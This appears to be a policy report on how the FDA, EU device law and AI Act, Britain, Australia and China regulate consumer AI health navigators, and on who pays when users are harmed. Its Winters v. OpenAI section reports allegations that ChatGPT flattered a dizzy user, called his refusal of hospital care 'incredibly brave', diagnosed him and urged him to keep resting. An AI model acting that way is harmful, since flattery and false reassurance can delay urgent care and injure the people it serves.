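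According to Cooley's *FDA Opens Aperture for Wearables in Latest General Wellness Guidance* (2026), the main change is that the FDA now expressly accepts that a wearable's non-invasive sensor can estimate blood pressure, oxygen saturation, blood glucose or heart-rate variability for wellness purposes. The maker must not offer the readings for diagnosing or managing disease, present the product as a substitute for an authorized device, or use the readings to guide medical care. If the values look like those used in clinics, the maker must have validated them.

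The guidance also lets a wellness product tell users, when a reading falls outside the range suitable for wellness use, that seeing a health professional may be helpful. The notice must not name a disease, call the reading abnormal, give a clinical threshold or recommend treatment. The product also must not provide continuing alerts for managing a disease.

A wellness watch could therefore have told the dizzy woman that a professional evaluation might be helpful, but not that her pulse was abnormally low and her heart drug might be responsible. The second message would have helped her much more, but it would have made the product look like a medical device. This gives developers a reason to be vague when a user needs specific advice.

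The new text is also somewhat unclear about whether products may refer to specific diseases. One passage allows a claim that healthy habits may help people live well with type 2 diabetes, while a later one disqualifies products whose labelling refers to specific diseases. The later passage probably concerns products that report body measurements, but the text isn't explicit. Covington also found ambiguities that could make the text hard to apply.

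The FDA revised its decision-support guidance on the same day and issued a small correction on January 29. It interprets the statute's exclusion as not covering software that gives a clinician one specific diagnosis or treatment instead of a set of options. But the FDA now says it will not enforce device requirements against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets all the other conditions. Under those conditions, for example, a program could recommend a single antibiotic for a doctor to consider.

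The FDA is choosing not to enforce the device rules, so the program legally remains a device. The agency would still focus on software that predicts a heart attack or similar event within the next 24 hours. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) concludes that the revision is not a fundamental move towards deregulation. The revision barely helps consumer navigators, because software must still be for a health professional to qualify.

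### The dispute over WHOOP's blood-pressure feature

The clearest recent dispute about this boundary involved WHOOP, which makes a fitness wristband. In 2025 the company added Blood Pressure Insights, a feature that estimates a user's blood pressure each morning from heart rate and blood-flow patterns during sleep. The user first calibrates it with an ordinary blood-pressure cuff. According to SGB Media's *Whoop Gets a Win for BPI Feature*, the company trained its model on more than 32,000 sleep sessions from over 11,000 members.

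WHOOP told the FDA that its blood pressure feature was for wellness and fell under the lifestyle exclusion. The agency disagreed in its July 14, 2025 warning letter, *WHOOP, Inc* (2025). It reasoned that estimating blood pressure is "inherently associated" with diagnosing high or low blood pressure, whatever the company says the estimate is for.

The FDA supported this conclusion with the company's claims and the product's design. WHOOP had advertised "medical-grade health & performance insights" and told users that higher blood pressure might indicate poor sleep. The app displayed the estimate on a green, yellow and orange gauge, which the FDA took to show a target range. The FDA also argued that the feature was not low-risk, because a falsely low estimate could lead someone with high blood pressure to delay treatment and have a stroke or heart attack.

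In *WHOOP, There It Is*, Karow (2026), a medical-technology consultant, objected that the FDA's reasoning would make a bathroom scale a medical device because doctors use weight to diagnose obesity. She also noted that other fitness products use similar colours. But she thought WHOOP had weakened its case by using the term "medical-grade" and by selling the feature in the same subscription tier as its FDA-cleared medical functions.

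In its January guidance, the FDA then adopted a position much closer to WHOOP's. One example is a wrist-worn product that reports blood pressure along with sleep and pulse. The FDA considers it a low-risk wellness product if its maker has validated the blood-pressure values and makes no claim that implies medical use.

WHOOP had also dropped the "medical-grade" description of the feature by January, according to Karow. A company spokesperson told MedTech Dive, an industry news site, that WHOOP had adjusted the boundaries on the dial so that users would not think it was classifying their blood pressure clinically. On June 17, 2026, the FDA closed the case with a second letter, *WHOOP, Inc* (2026). The agency said that it did not intend to enforce device requirements against the feature "as modified", and that this decision did not cover any other product or any later change.

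WHOOP won the dispute and kept the feature on sale throughout, but the outcome is a limited precedent. The FDA did not say the feature was not a device. Because the company and the agency had both changed their positions, the letter also doesn't show whether the old gauge would have been acceptable under the new policy.

The FDA's reversal on risk matters more for health navigators. In its warning letter, the agency worried that a user might trust a wrong number. Under the wellness guidance, it instead considers whether a product pierces the skin, sits inside the body or uses a technology, such as a laser, that could cause harm without specific controls. It also asks makers to consider whether it already regulates similar products. In one example, the FDA acknowledges that an exercise tracker may be inaccurate but still calls it low-risk because it makes no disease claims.

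A chatbot never touches its user, so it would probably pass most of this risk test even if its advice were dangerous. Whether it qualifies as a wellness product therefore depends almost entirely on its purpose.

### Four answers from one navigator

The table applies the four questions to four invented answers. The classifications follow the most likely reading of the law and guidance and are not FDA decisions.

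| Answer | Device definition | Statutory exclusion | Wellness policy | Likely FDA position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Your potassium is 3.1. The laboratory's range is 3.5 to 5.0." | Not met | Display of laboratory results | Not needed | Not a device |
| "A regular bedtime may help you sleep better." | Not met | Healthy lifestyle | Qualifies | Not a device |
| "You probably have pneumonia." | Met | None | Does not qualify | Device, but the FDA tolerates simple symptom checklists |
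| "Your slow pulse is harmless, so you don't need urgent care." | Met | None | Does not qualify | Device, but the FDA tolerates simple questionnaires about where to seek care |

**Explaining a laboratory result.** The exclusion covers the potassium answer because it reports only a number and general background. If the software adds that the user's blood-pressure tablets probably caused the low level, it is interpreting the result, and the exclusion no longer applies. Telling the user to stop the tablets would be treatment advice. The 2022 policy treats software that helps patients think of suitable questions for their doctor as education, so the navigator could instead suggest asking whether any of the user's medicines can lower potassium. Many users will want the software to tell them what the result means for them, which the exclusion does not cover.

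Sleep coaching is the easiest case. Software can record sleep patterns, recommend a bedtime and even say that good sleep, as part of a healthy lifestyle, may help people live well with anxiety, all without falling under device law. The law does cover software that analyses a user's breathing overnight and tells her that she has sleep apnoea, a disorder in which breathing repeatedly stops. That function might use the same sensor and screen as the coaching, but it diagnoses a disease.

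Telling a user that she probably has pneumonia is close to diagnosis in the ordinary sense, and no exclusion covers it. But the FDA said in its 2022 policy that it would not enforce device rules against software that uses a checklist of common signs and symptoms to list possible conditions and advise when to consult a professional. Older symptom checkers could rely on this policy.

A conversational navigator probably cannot do the same. In its 2024 discussion document on generative AI, the FDA listed software that gives patients a patient-specific diagnosis or treatment recommendation among the products it focuses on. It also questioned whether its existing policies for particular low-risk uses would cover generative versions of the same tools. Its example was an app that tells users about known interactions between a herb and a drug. A conventional version can report interactions from the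 literature, but a generative version might invent one or direct the user to a different treatment.

**Advising against urgent care.** The 2022 policy also covers software that uses a symptom questionnaire to recommend the most appropriate type of health-care facility. A developer could argue that a navigator does the same thing in conversation. The argument is weaker when the software interprets a pulse reading and tells the user it is harmless. The wellness policy doesn't support the developer in that case, because it allows a notice that encourages a professional evaluation, not one that discourages it.

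The FDA is stricter with some software for clinicians than with consumer questionnaires. It counts as a device any program that uses a radiologist's findings and other patient information to tell a hospital whether to transfer someone with a suspected stroke. A professional can question that program's output, but nobody checks a consumer questionnaire's advice before the user acts on it. The FDA tolerates consumer questionnaires because it considers them lower risk. That may be true of a fixed list of questions that mostly sends people to care, but the emergencies that ChatGPT Health missed are good evidence against assuming that every chatbot that gives triage advice is lower risk too.

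### How much "not for diagnosis" counts

A disclaimer is evidence of what the developer intends, but FDA regulations allow the agency to weigh it against other evidence, including the company's statements, the product's design and the circumstances of its sale. According to the 2022 policy, those circumstances can include the company's knowledge that people use the product for a purpose the company does not advertise.

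In the WHOOP case, the FDA decided that the disclaimers could not outweigh a design that produced blood-pressure estimates. It also took people's use of the feature to monitor their high blood pressure as evidence that the disclaimers did not work. Karow thought this evidence was weak because the FDA had not said how many people used the feature that way. *FDA Warning Letter Reminds Industry That Wellness Claims Only Go So Far*, a legal commentary on Mondaq, concluded more broadly that a product's features can establish its intended use even without an express disease claim.

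Disclaimers still have some effect. In its January guidance, the FDA accepts a wearable for elite athletes that measures lactate and haemoglobin, noting among other facts a statement that the product is not for diagnosis. The maker also advertises the product to athletes and labels it for exercise only, which fits the disclaimer. The FDA expects all of a wellness product's labelling and marketing to match its stated purpose.

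By this standard, a health navigator's disclaimer is weakest when the product's design invites the disclaimed use, as Copilot Health's does. Importing medical records and accepting questions about new symptoms would also help the FDA argue that a developer intends its software for medical use. A general chatbot without these features has a better defence under the 2022 policy, which does not count general-purpose products as devices.

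A developer could make its disclaimer more credible by having the software decline to name a likely disease. However, the test by Weissman and colleagues suggests that written instructions alone would not ensure that the software declines in emergencies. If the software refused to assess a dangerous symptom and did not tell the user where to get help, it could also delay care.

A weak disclaimer does not by itself bring enforcement. The FDA would have to decide that the product was worth pursuing, and the company could challenge the agency's interpretation in court. A developer that avoids device law is still subject to the FTC if it makes deceptive health claims.

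### The FDA's position on chatbots and health spaces

The FDA has said little about products such as Health in ChatGPT, and its general statements are inconsistent. On the day of the January guidance, Marty Makary, then the FDA commissioner, told Fox Business that companies whose device or software was "simply providing information" could do that without FDA regulation, as Karow reported. Developers welcomed such reassurance, but a television interview cannot change the statute. Because a diagnosis is also information, the phrase leaves unclear which software falls outside regulation.

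The 2024 discussion document, by contrast, includes patient-specific diagnosis and treatment advice in the FDA's focus, but the FDA said the document did not set policy. The agency's August 2026 discussion paper leaves open which generative AI functions are devices, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

In September 2026, MedTech Dive reported that commercial chatbots did not fall under the FDA's purview. That fairly describes the agency's practice at the time, but it is not a rule exempting every chatbot. If a developer adds a function that meets the device definition and no exclusion applies, the FDA has legal authority over it, even if the agency has never acted against a similar product. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told the site that she considered commercial chatbots one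 of the more dangerous uses of generative AI in health.

If the FDA did act, it would normally hold the navigator's developer responsible. Under the 2022 policy, a company is not a device manufacturer merely because its phones can run a medical app or its app store distributes one. The foundation-model company would probably also fall outside the rules if it sold a general model with no medical purpose, but the developer would still have to answer for how that model performed in its product. The FDA has long treated other off-the-shelf software in devices this way.

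The FDA has not yet authorized a navigator that could serve as a precedent. A spokesperson for the Department of Health and Human Services told MedTech Dive in September 2026 that the FDA had authorized more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, but none that used generative AI, and therefore no generative device for patients. The agency had given a few generative tools "breakthrough" status, which can speed up development and review but does not allow a company to sell the product. Two of those tools draft reports on chest X-rays, so their users would be clinicians.

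Some patient-facing generative products operate without FDA authorization. In 2024 Dexcom, which makes glucose sensors, added a feature that turns a user's readings into personal wellness recommendations, and said that it did not need FDA review. Limbic, whose AI voice agent provides cognitive behavioural therapy by telephone, joined the FDA's TEMPO pilot, which exempts participants from needing authorization before sale while they collect data from real use. The pilot could give the FDA evidence about how patients fare with such software, which the agency does not get from developers that stay outside device law.

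## How do Europe and other countries classify it?

The European Union classifies software that judges how urgent a person's symptoms are as a medical device if its developer offers it for that purpose, and an independent body must assess it before sale. A navigator offered only for wellness or general information is not covered by the device rules, even if some users ask it about chest pain. Britain and Australia make a similar distinction. China's device rules depend more on the kind of data the software analyses.

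### Intended purpose in EU law

The EU's Medical Device Regulation (MDR), which took effect in May 2021, covers software that its maker intends for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing, monitoring, predicting or treating a disease. Authorities determine the intended purpose from the maker's label, instructions, advertising and clinical evaluation. The MDR's preamble excludes general-purpose software, even when a hospital uses it, and software for lifestyle and well-being.

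The EU's Court of Justice ruled on what counts as a medical device in two cases under earlier device law. The 2012 case concerned BioSemi's system for recording electrical signals from the brain, which the company did not offer for medical use. The Court held that such a product is a medical device only if its maker intends a medical purpose. In 2017 it held that a program that checks a patient's own data for drug interactions and excessive doses is a medical device, even though the program never acts on the body.

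The navigator that told the dizzy woman to rest resembles the prescribing program, because it drew a medical conclusion from one person's records, symptoms and pulse. The developer's statement to users that the product was not for diagnosis would carry some weight in Europe, where the maker's description of the product is the main evidence. But that description includes advertising, so a developer that invites users to discuss their symptoms, as Microsoft does, would find it hard to rely on such a disclaimer. A developer that never mentions symptoms has a better defence, even if its software gives the same answers.

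Liu and Liu would close this gap by basing certification on what a product demonstrably does, regardless of its marketing. That would depart from the MDR, and someone would have to test general chatbots to find out which ones give medical advice, though most of them probably do.

### Rule 11 and the outside assessor

The MDR sorts devices into classes I, IIa, IIb and III, from lowest to highest risk. A developer can certify class I software itself. For class IIa and above, the developer needs an assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has designated to assess devices, before it can apply the CE mark and sell the product. Class III devices generally also need a clinical investigation, a study in people. In December 2025, 51 notified bodies were working under the MDR, according to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament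 and of the Council* (2025).

Under Rule 11 of the MDR, software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is normally in class IIa. It is in class IIb if those decisions may cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or lead to surgery, and in class III if they may cause death or irreversible harm. Software that monitors the body is also in class IIa, or in IIb if it tracks vital signs whose changes could put the patient in immediate danger. All other software is in class I.

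The law firm Bristows found in *A forensic dissection of revised classification Rule 11* that very little software is left for class I. One official example of class I is software that supports conception. A contraception app is in class IIb under a separate rule, so apps that use the same temperature readings can fall into either class, depending on what their makers promise. The consultancy Johner Institute gives another class I example, a preventive training app that recommends workouts.

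Bristows' main criticism is that Rule 11 classifies software by how bad the outcome could be, without accounting for how likely it is. Read literally, the rule could put almost any symptom checker in class III, since a wrong answer may cause a death. Official guidance softens this by factoring in how serious the patient's condition is and how strongly the software influences the decision. Software that itself diagnoses or treats has the strongest influence, followed by software that "drives" care, which includes triage, and then software that only "informs" it.

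The table shows how the current rule would classify the navigator used by the woman with the slow pulse, assuming it counts as a device. It also covers two proposed versions of the rule, one from the European Commission and one from COCIR, a trade association for medical imaging and health IT. The classifications are the most likely readings, not official decisions.

| Version of Rule 11 | Likely class | Reason |
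|---|---|---|
| Current text, read literally | III | Bad advice about a dangerously slow pulse may cause death |
| Current text, with official guidance | IIb | The software performs triage in a critical situation |
| Commission's proposal | IIb or III | Triage in a critical situation is in IIb, but an overlapping clause on the risk of death could put it in III |
| COCIR's main proposal | III | No health professional reviews the advice before she acts on it |

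All four versions require assessment by a notified body. Its assessors could have asked how the developer handled incomplete medication lists, and refused a certificate if the developer relied on a warning on a settings page. The exact class therefore matters less to the woman than whether her navigator counts as a medical device.

A developer that picks too low a class may face a lawsuit as well as regulatory action. In 2024 a Hamburg appeals court ruled in a competitor's lawsuit that a dermatology app sold as class I belonged in at least class IIa. The app therefore needed a notified body's assessment, even though doctors made the diagnosis from the photographs and answers it collected from patients.

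### The proposal to revise Rule 11

On December 16, 2025, the Commission proposed to simplify the MDR, which it considers too slow and expensive for many makers. It expects the whole package to save more than €3 billion a year. The Commission's summary lists software among the products that would move to lower risk classes. Baker McKenzie's *The EU's 2025 proposal to simplify the medical and in vitro diagnostic* (2025), another law firm's analysis, notes that products reaching the lowest class would no longer need a notified body. According to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, a Commission official said the aim was to match the class more closely to clinical risk.

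The proposed wording does not clearly achieve this. It makes class I the default, then lists exceptions for critical, serious and non-serious situations that together seem to cover every patient. COCIR's *Targeted revision of EU MDR Rule 11 for medical device software* (2026) concludes that class I does not appear possible under the new rule. Bristows also expects no software to move down to class I, and Solicitors Journal's *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation* takes much the same view. These readings fit the text better than the Commission's summary, although later guidance could change the result.

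The proposal would also write the distinction between "driving" and "informing" care into law. COCIR objects that makers could then choose a lower class by describing their product as only informative. A navigator's developer would have reason to do so. But the international definition of informing care requires that the information not trigger immediate or near-term action. Telling someone with a slow pulse to rest instead of going to hospital does not meet that definition.

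COCIR would replace the distinction with one that is easier to check, based on whether a health professional reviews the output before anyone acts on it. With that review, software for critical and serious conditions would be in class IIa. Without it, the software would be in class III for critical conditions and IIb for serious ones. This would suit COCIR's members, many of which sell software to hospitals, and would disadvantage consumer navigators. It still ranks risk sensibly, because a doctor can catch an error that the dizzy woman could not. COCIR also offers a simpler version without class III, which would put her navigator in IIb.

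Other parts of the Commission's proposal would help developers more than the new Rule 11:

- A notified body and a maker could agree in advance on how to handle certain changes, as Natural Cycles has done with the FDA.
- Certificates would no longer expire after five years, and the notified body would review the product periodically instead.
- For class IIa and IIb products, the notified body would examine fewer technical files.
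- Makers would have 30 days instead of 15 to report some serious incidents, but not those involving death or a serious deterioration in health.

The first change matters most for a product built on a language model that its supplier keeps replacing. The third might reduce scrutiny of the part of a navigator that needs it, if the notified body chose a different product as the representative sample. Several member states were cautious about the combined effect of such simplifications, according to the Council of the EU's June progress report, *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026).

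The proposal was not yet law in early December 2026. On November 25, Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported that the European Parliament was due to vote in December. The Parliament's health committee has since approved a position that largely keeps the Commission's text, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. Parliament and the member states must still agree on a final version, so the current Rule 11 continues to apply.

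### Products with a European certificate

Some symptom checkers have met the MDR's requirements. Ada is certified in class IIa. It may question members of the public about their symptoms and suggest possible causes and a next step, but its maker tells people not to use it in an emergency. It asks structured questions, which makes its behaviour much easier to test than that of software that converses freely.

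Prof. Valmed, a German product built on a language model, received a class IIb certificate in 2025. It answers medical questions from a collection of validated sources, and only health professionals may use it. The certificate shows that a product built on a language model can pass a European assessment, but it is weaker evidence that a consumer navigator could, because Prof. Valmed's users can recognise a bad answer and it covers a narrower range of subjects than the public might ask about.

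### When the AI Act adds duties

The EU's general law on artificial intelligence, the AI Act, treats a medical device as high-risk if AI is the device itself or a safety component of it, and an outside body must assess the device. In practice this covers AI software from class IIa upwards, so the woman's navigator would be high-risk if it were a device. A wellness coach or a class I app would not be high-risk.

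The Act also separately lists high-risk uses, including the triage of patients in emergency care. That entry is probably meant for hospitals and ambulance services, but it could cover a navigator whose developer offered it to them.

The developer of a high-risk system must manage its risks, use suitable data, keep technical records, and design the software to log events automatically. The developer must also provide clear instructions, allow human oversight, and achieve appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. If another company supplies the foundation model, the two companies must agree in writing on the information and technical access the developer needs. This agreement would give the developer some of the control over its supplier that device duties require.

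Many of these duties overlap with the MDR's, and the Act lets a maker combine the paperwork. MDCG (2025), the group of national device authorities that advises on the rules, stresses that a product must still comply fully with both laws. The logs would be the most useful addition for the woman, because an investigator could use them to find out what the software read and which version answered her.

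Human oversight is hard to apply to a navigator. A nurse can monitor and overrule a system in a hospital, but at home only the user is present, and the Act exempts her from a professional operator's duties because she uses the software privately. The developer could employ clinicians to review risky conversations or program the software to transfer them to a nurse line, but the Act doesn't specify which measures would be enough.

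These high-risk duties do not apply yet. The 2026 Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, postponed them to August 2, 2028 for medical devices and to December 2, 2027 for the separate list of uses. The European Parliament had backed the same dates in March, according to *EU "Digital Omnibus on AI"*, a summary by the Portuguese innovation institute IPN. Products already on sale when the duties begin will come under them only if their design changes significantly. A developer that regularly replaces its model could soon lose this exemption.

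The AI Act's high-risk duties may never apply to devices directly. The Commission's proposal to revise the MDR would move devices to a part of the Act under which most of these duties reach a product only through its sector's own laws. The Commission could then write AI requirements into device law. Several member states support this because it would create a single set of rules for devices. The Standing Committee of European Doctors (CPME, 2026) disagreed in a March position paper, arguing that the AI Act should continue to apply and that more guidance would solve the overlap. The doctors have the stronger case until the replacement requirements exist, because the proposal would remove known duties without specifying their replacements.

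### Chatbot notices and wellness labels

One duty in the AI Act covers consumer navigators whether or not they are devices. Since August 2, 2026, providers have had to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. A violation can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher for a large company. People must also be told when they are exposed to a system that infers emotions from their voice or face, a requirement that would affect the adviser that Abbasian and Jain proposed.

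The notice would have helped the dizzy woman very little, because she already knew that she was using software.

The European Health Data Space also requires a label for wellness apps, but only if the maker claims that the app can exchange data with electronic health-record systems. The label lists the types of health data the app can exchange under the common European specifications and is valid for at most three years. The maker issues the label itself and registers the app in a public EU database.

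A European navigator that imported medical records would probably need the label. The label could reduce errors when data move between systems, but it does not certify that the advice is sound. Users may easily mistake an official-looking label about data exchange for approval of the product, so developers would have to explain the difference.

### Health spaces that Europeans cannot use

Europeans could not use OpenAI's early health space, and its current Health feature is available only in the United States. Microsoft's Copilot Health and Apple's study are also limited to the United States. Google previewed its health coach in October 2025, initially for US-based Fitbit subscribers with Android phones, as Xie and colleagues describe.

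The companies have said little in public about why, so outsiders can't tell how much each possible reason counted. Device law is a plausible reason, because a space that reads records and discusses symptoms looks more like a medical device than a general chatbot does. The GDPR's strict rules on health data are another. There is also a practical obstacle, since connectors such as b.well and HealthEx rely on American record networks, and Europe's common format for health records is still years away.

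Europeans without access to the health space still ask the ordinary chatbot about their health. A survey cited by the MHRA (2025) estimated that chatbots are the most frequent source of health information for just under one in ten people in Britain. Those users avoid the privacy risks of connecting their records but miss the more accurate advice that personal data can sometimes bring.

### The United Kingdom

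Great Britain still uses rules based on the EU directives that the MDR replaced, while Northern Ireland follows the MDR. Under those directives, most standalone software was in class I, so a developer could certify it without outside review. A symptom checker that uses only typed answers may therefore need an outside assessor in France but not in England. The British rules would be stricter for the woman's navigator, because they put products for monitoring vital functions in a higher class.

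The UK definition of a medical device also depends on what the maker intends the product to do. The law firm Bird & Bird's *AI as a medical device* gives the example of a tool that analyses a user's information over time and advises on how to prevent particular conditions, which may be a device. It contrasts this with a tool that works like a search engine, selecting general information about conditions to match what the user typed, which may fall outside the rules. A health navigator that reads months of pulse data is much closer to the first tool.

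The MHRA's 2023 view that a general chatbot without medical claims is unlikely to be a device still favours the large developers, but its later work is less favourable to them. The *AI Airlock Scope of Intended Purpose Simulation Report*, from a programme in which the MHRA examines new AI products with their makers, acknowledges that a maker's intent does not always determine what a language model produces. The *AI Airlock Phase 2 Programme Report* adds that the model alone can significantly change a product's behaviour. It also warns that people may check a system less carefully once it has been right many times, which is a particular danger for a user with no medical training.

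A vague description does not protect a developer either. The NHS's *Writing an intended purpose statement for software medical devices* tells developers to specify the product's function, patients, users and setting, and notes that the MHRA interprets these as broadly as possible. If a developer doesn't state that its software is unsuitable for people on heart drugs, the agency may assume that they are intended users.

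The MHRA has also addressed disclaimers in its guidance on AI scribes, which turn a doctor's conversation with a patient into notes. According to Bristows' *New MHRA guidance on regulation of ambient voice technology*, the agency expects makers to anticipate misuse of the flexible models inside these products and design against it. It treats "not for diagnosis" as a safety warning and does not consider that enough. The guidance covers tools for clinicians, but the reasoning applies more strongly to a consumer using software without a clinician.

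Britain may soon change its approach. In September 2025 the MHRA launched a National Commission on the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, which was to recommend a new framework in 2026. Its call for evidence, published that December, covered the safety of AI products after release and the division of responsibility among regulators, companies, health-care organisations and individuals. Dividing responsibility is the harder problem for health navigators, because most of the parties behind an answer never deal with the patient.

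### Australia and China

Australia's Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA) regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, monitor, predict or treat a disease. The TGA applies the same test to language models, so a general chatbot is not regulated as a medical device as long as its developer gives it no medical purpose. Australia also excludes some apps that help people stay healthy or manage a non-serious condition without recommending a specific treatment.

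Since 2021, Australian law has ranked diagnostic software partly by who receives the result, much as COCIR proposes for Europe. Software that tells a member of the public about a condition that could kill them without urgent treatment is in class III. If it gives the same information to a health professional who makes the diagnosis, it is in class IIb. The woman's navigator would probably be in class III because no qualified person reviews its output before it reaches the patient, a reason the Australian rule makes clearer than Rule 11 does.

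In China, several authorities share responsibility for this software. Under 2021 guidelines from the device regulator, the National Medical Products Administration, AI software is a device if it analyses data from medical devices for a medical use. If its algorithm is new and it helps to make clinical decisions, it belongs in class III, the highest of three classes. Software that processes only other information, such as patients' descriptions of their symptoms or the conclusions of test reports, is not a device.

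A navigation chatbot that advised the woman based only on her typed symptoms would fall outside Chinese device law, however dangerous its advice. It could become a device if it analysed her pulse readings for a medical purpose, because the guidelines can extend to readings from general-purpose equipment. The European approach makes more sense, because people can also die from bad advice about typed symptoms.

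Other Chinese rules partly fill the gap. Since 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the public have been responsible for the content it produces, and services that can influence public opinion need a security assessment. Liu and Liu describe China's approach as provider accountability, security review and content control. The 2022 rules for online medical care forbid AI software to replace doctors in providing treatment and ban automatically generated prescriptions. They apply to licensed online hospitals, so it is less clear how far they restrict a consumer chatbot that claims to offer only information.

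### What triggers coverage in each place

| Rules | What brings a navigator under them | Outside check before sale | Who enforces them |
|---|---|---|---|
| US device law | Intent to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, judged from claims, design and known use | FDA review for many devices above the lowest class | FDA |
| EU device law | Medical purpose, judged mainly from the maker's own materials | Notified body from class IIa | National device authorities |
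| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | AI device that needs a notified body | Part of the device assessment, from August 2028 | National authorities |
| EU AI Act, chatbot notice | Direct interaction with people | None | National authorities; the EU's AI Office for some systems whose provider also built the model |
| EU wellness label | Claim to exchange data with health-record systems | None; the maker issues the label | National market authorities |
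| Great Britain | Medical purpose, which the MHRA reads broadly | Approved body above class I | MHRA |
| Australia | Medical purpose, unless an exclusion applies | Entry in the TGA's register, with evidence that depends on the class | TGA |
| China, device law | Medical use of data from devices | Registration for classes II and III | National and provincial drug and device authorities |
| China, generative AI rules | Offering generated content to the public | Security assessment for services that can influence public opinion | Cyberspace Administration of China and other agencies |

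## Who pays when a user is harmed?

For now, injured users mostly bear the cost themselves. By early December 2026, no American court had decided whether a developer must pay for a chatbot's bad medical advice, although several suits against OpenAI raise the question. Users' best claims are probably ordinary negligence and defective design, because neither requires a court to treat a software company as a doctor. Users will often find it hardest to prove that better advice would have prevented the injury. New European rules make this easier to prove, but they cover only software placed on the market after December 9, 2026.

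### Six routes to compensation

State law mostly governs compensation for injuries in the United States. The table uses California's rules where states differ, because many of the suits are there.

| Route | What the injured person must prove | Main difficulty with a health navigator |
|---|---|---|
| Malpractice | A professional owed them care, fell below the profession's standard and so injured them; this usually takes expert witnesses | The developer is not a licensed professional |
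| Ordinary negligence | The developer failed to take reasonable care, and this caused the injury | Most of the evidence is inside the company |
| Strict product liability | The product had a defective design that caused the injury, whether or not its maker was careless | A court may decide that software is not a product |
| Failure to warn | The developer knew or should have known of a danger that users would not recognise, and a proper warning would have prevented the injury | Users often ignore warnings |
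| Negligence per se | The developer broke a safety law meant to protect people like them from this kind of injury, and the breach caused it | It is unsettled whether licensing laws apply |
| Consumer-protection law | The developer used an unlawful, unfair or misleading business practice, and they lost money or property | In California it pays refunds, not damages for injury |

Malpractice law fits these cases worst. Matthew Bergman, one of the lawyers in the Winters case described below, said that a physician who gave ChatGPT's advice would be guilty of malpractice, according to Tech Justice Law's *Pastor Seeks Accountability After ChatGPT Allegedly Discouraged Him From Seeking Medical Care*. But the suit contains no malpractice claim, and leaving it out may help the plaintiff. California caps what a malpractice patient can recover for pain and suffering, at $470,000 in 2026 if the patient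 survives. The cap protects only licensed providers, so a developer that insists it is not a doctor cannot easily claim it.

Ordinary negligence is simpler because California law makes everyone responsible for injuries they cause through lack of ordinary care. No doctor-patient relationship is necessary.

Strict product liability shifts more of the burden to the company. Under *Barker v. Lull Engineering*, a 1978 California Supreme Court decision, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. It is also defective if the injured person shows that the design caused the injury and the maker can't then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. In the running example, the woman with the slow pulse would not have to find out which engineer forgot to have the software ask about her medicines, and OpenAI or another developer would have to justify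 leaving that question out of the design.

### Scott Winters and the recliner

Scott Winters, a 55-year-old former pastor from Florida, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco on July 22, 2026. The account below comes from his complaint, Tech Justice Law's *Winters v. OpenAI*. No court has tested its claims.

Winters began using ChatGPT in June 2024, when it ran on GPT-4o. That October he asked why his thigh went numb, and it listed possible causes and told him to consult a health-care provider. He later uploaded X-rays and laboratory results. He alleges that the reminders to see a professional faded as his questions became more personal, and that by March 2025 the software was giving him a daily schedule of supplement doses.

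On June 4, 2025, he felt dizzy at home and entered his blood-pressure readings. Four days later, a worse spell made him stop mid-sermon. An emergency crew examined him and said he appeared stable. ChatGPT then allegedly diagnosed dysautonomia, a disorder of the nerves that control functions such as blood pressure, and encouraged him to keep resting in his recliner. It told him he was already doing 90% of what a specialist clinic would recommend. When he wrote that people at his church thought he was crazy for not going to hospital, it called his choice "incredibly brave".

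Hours before his collapse, Winters reported tenderness in his groin, and ChatGPT told him it was very likely minor. On July 13 doctors found massive blood clots in both lungs (pulmonary embolism). They attributed the clots to lack of movement and said smaller clots might have caused the earlier dizziness.

These two medical opinions support different arguments. If weeks in the recliner caused the clots, the advice to stay there caused the harm. If small clots were already making him dizzy in early June, the advice cannot have caused the first ones, but it may have delayed treatment. Winters can argue both, and OpenAI can reply that if the clots were present on June 8, the emergency crew missed them too.

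OpenAI's public answer is that its chatbot is not intended to replace medical professionals, CBS News reported.

### How his claims fit the law

Winters makes eight claims. Two allege strict liability and two allege negligence, with one claim in each pair for defective design and the other for failure to warn. The other four are negligence per se, unfair competition, invasion of privacy, and a claim against Altman personally.

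Winters's design claims focus on ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, humanlike manner and flattery, which he says built up his trust. He argues that a safer design was feasible because ChatGPT already refuses some requests, such as those for copyrighted lyrics. That comparison is weak because a song is much easier to recognise than an emergency spread over weeks of conversation. A narrower argument would be stronger. The software had a record of his repeated near-fainting, and on June 10 it helped him get from the floor back to his chair without telling him to seek immediate care. Part of the complaint also seems to come from other suits, because it says consumers expect a chatbot not to encourage delusions, and delusions are not what injured Winters.

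The plaintiff says the product's only warning was a short notice that it could make mistakes and that users should check important information. He must also show that a better warning would have changed what he did. OpenAI will probably answer that he ignored his church and his wife, a registered nurse. He alleges that the software persuaded him not to listen to such people. If true, that would explain why a short notice didn't help him. A drug company can usually meet its duty to warn by informing the prescribing doctor, but the maker of a consumer health navigator has no such doctor to inform.

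The negligence per se claim relies on two California statutes. Section 2052 covers unlicensed medical practice, and section 4999.9 covers AI that implies its advice comes from a licensed human. If Winters proves a breach and the other elements, the court presumes that OpenAI was careless unless OpenAI shows that it acted as a careful person trying to obey the law would have.

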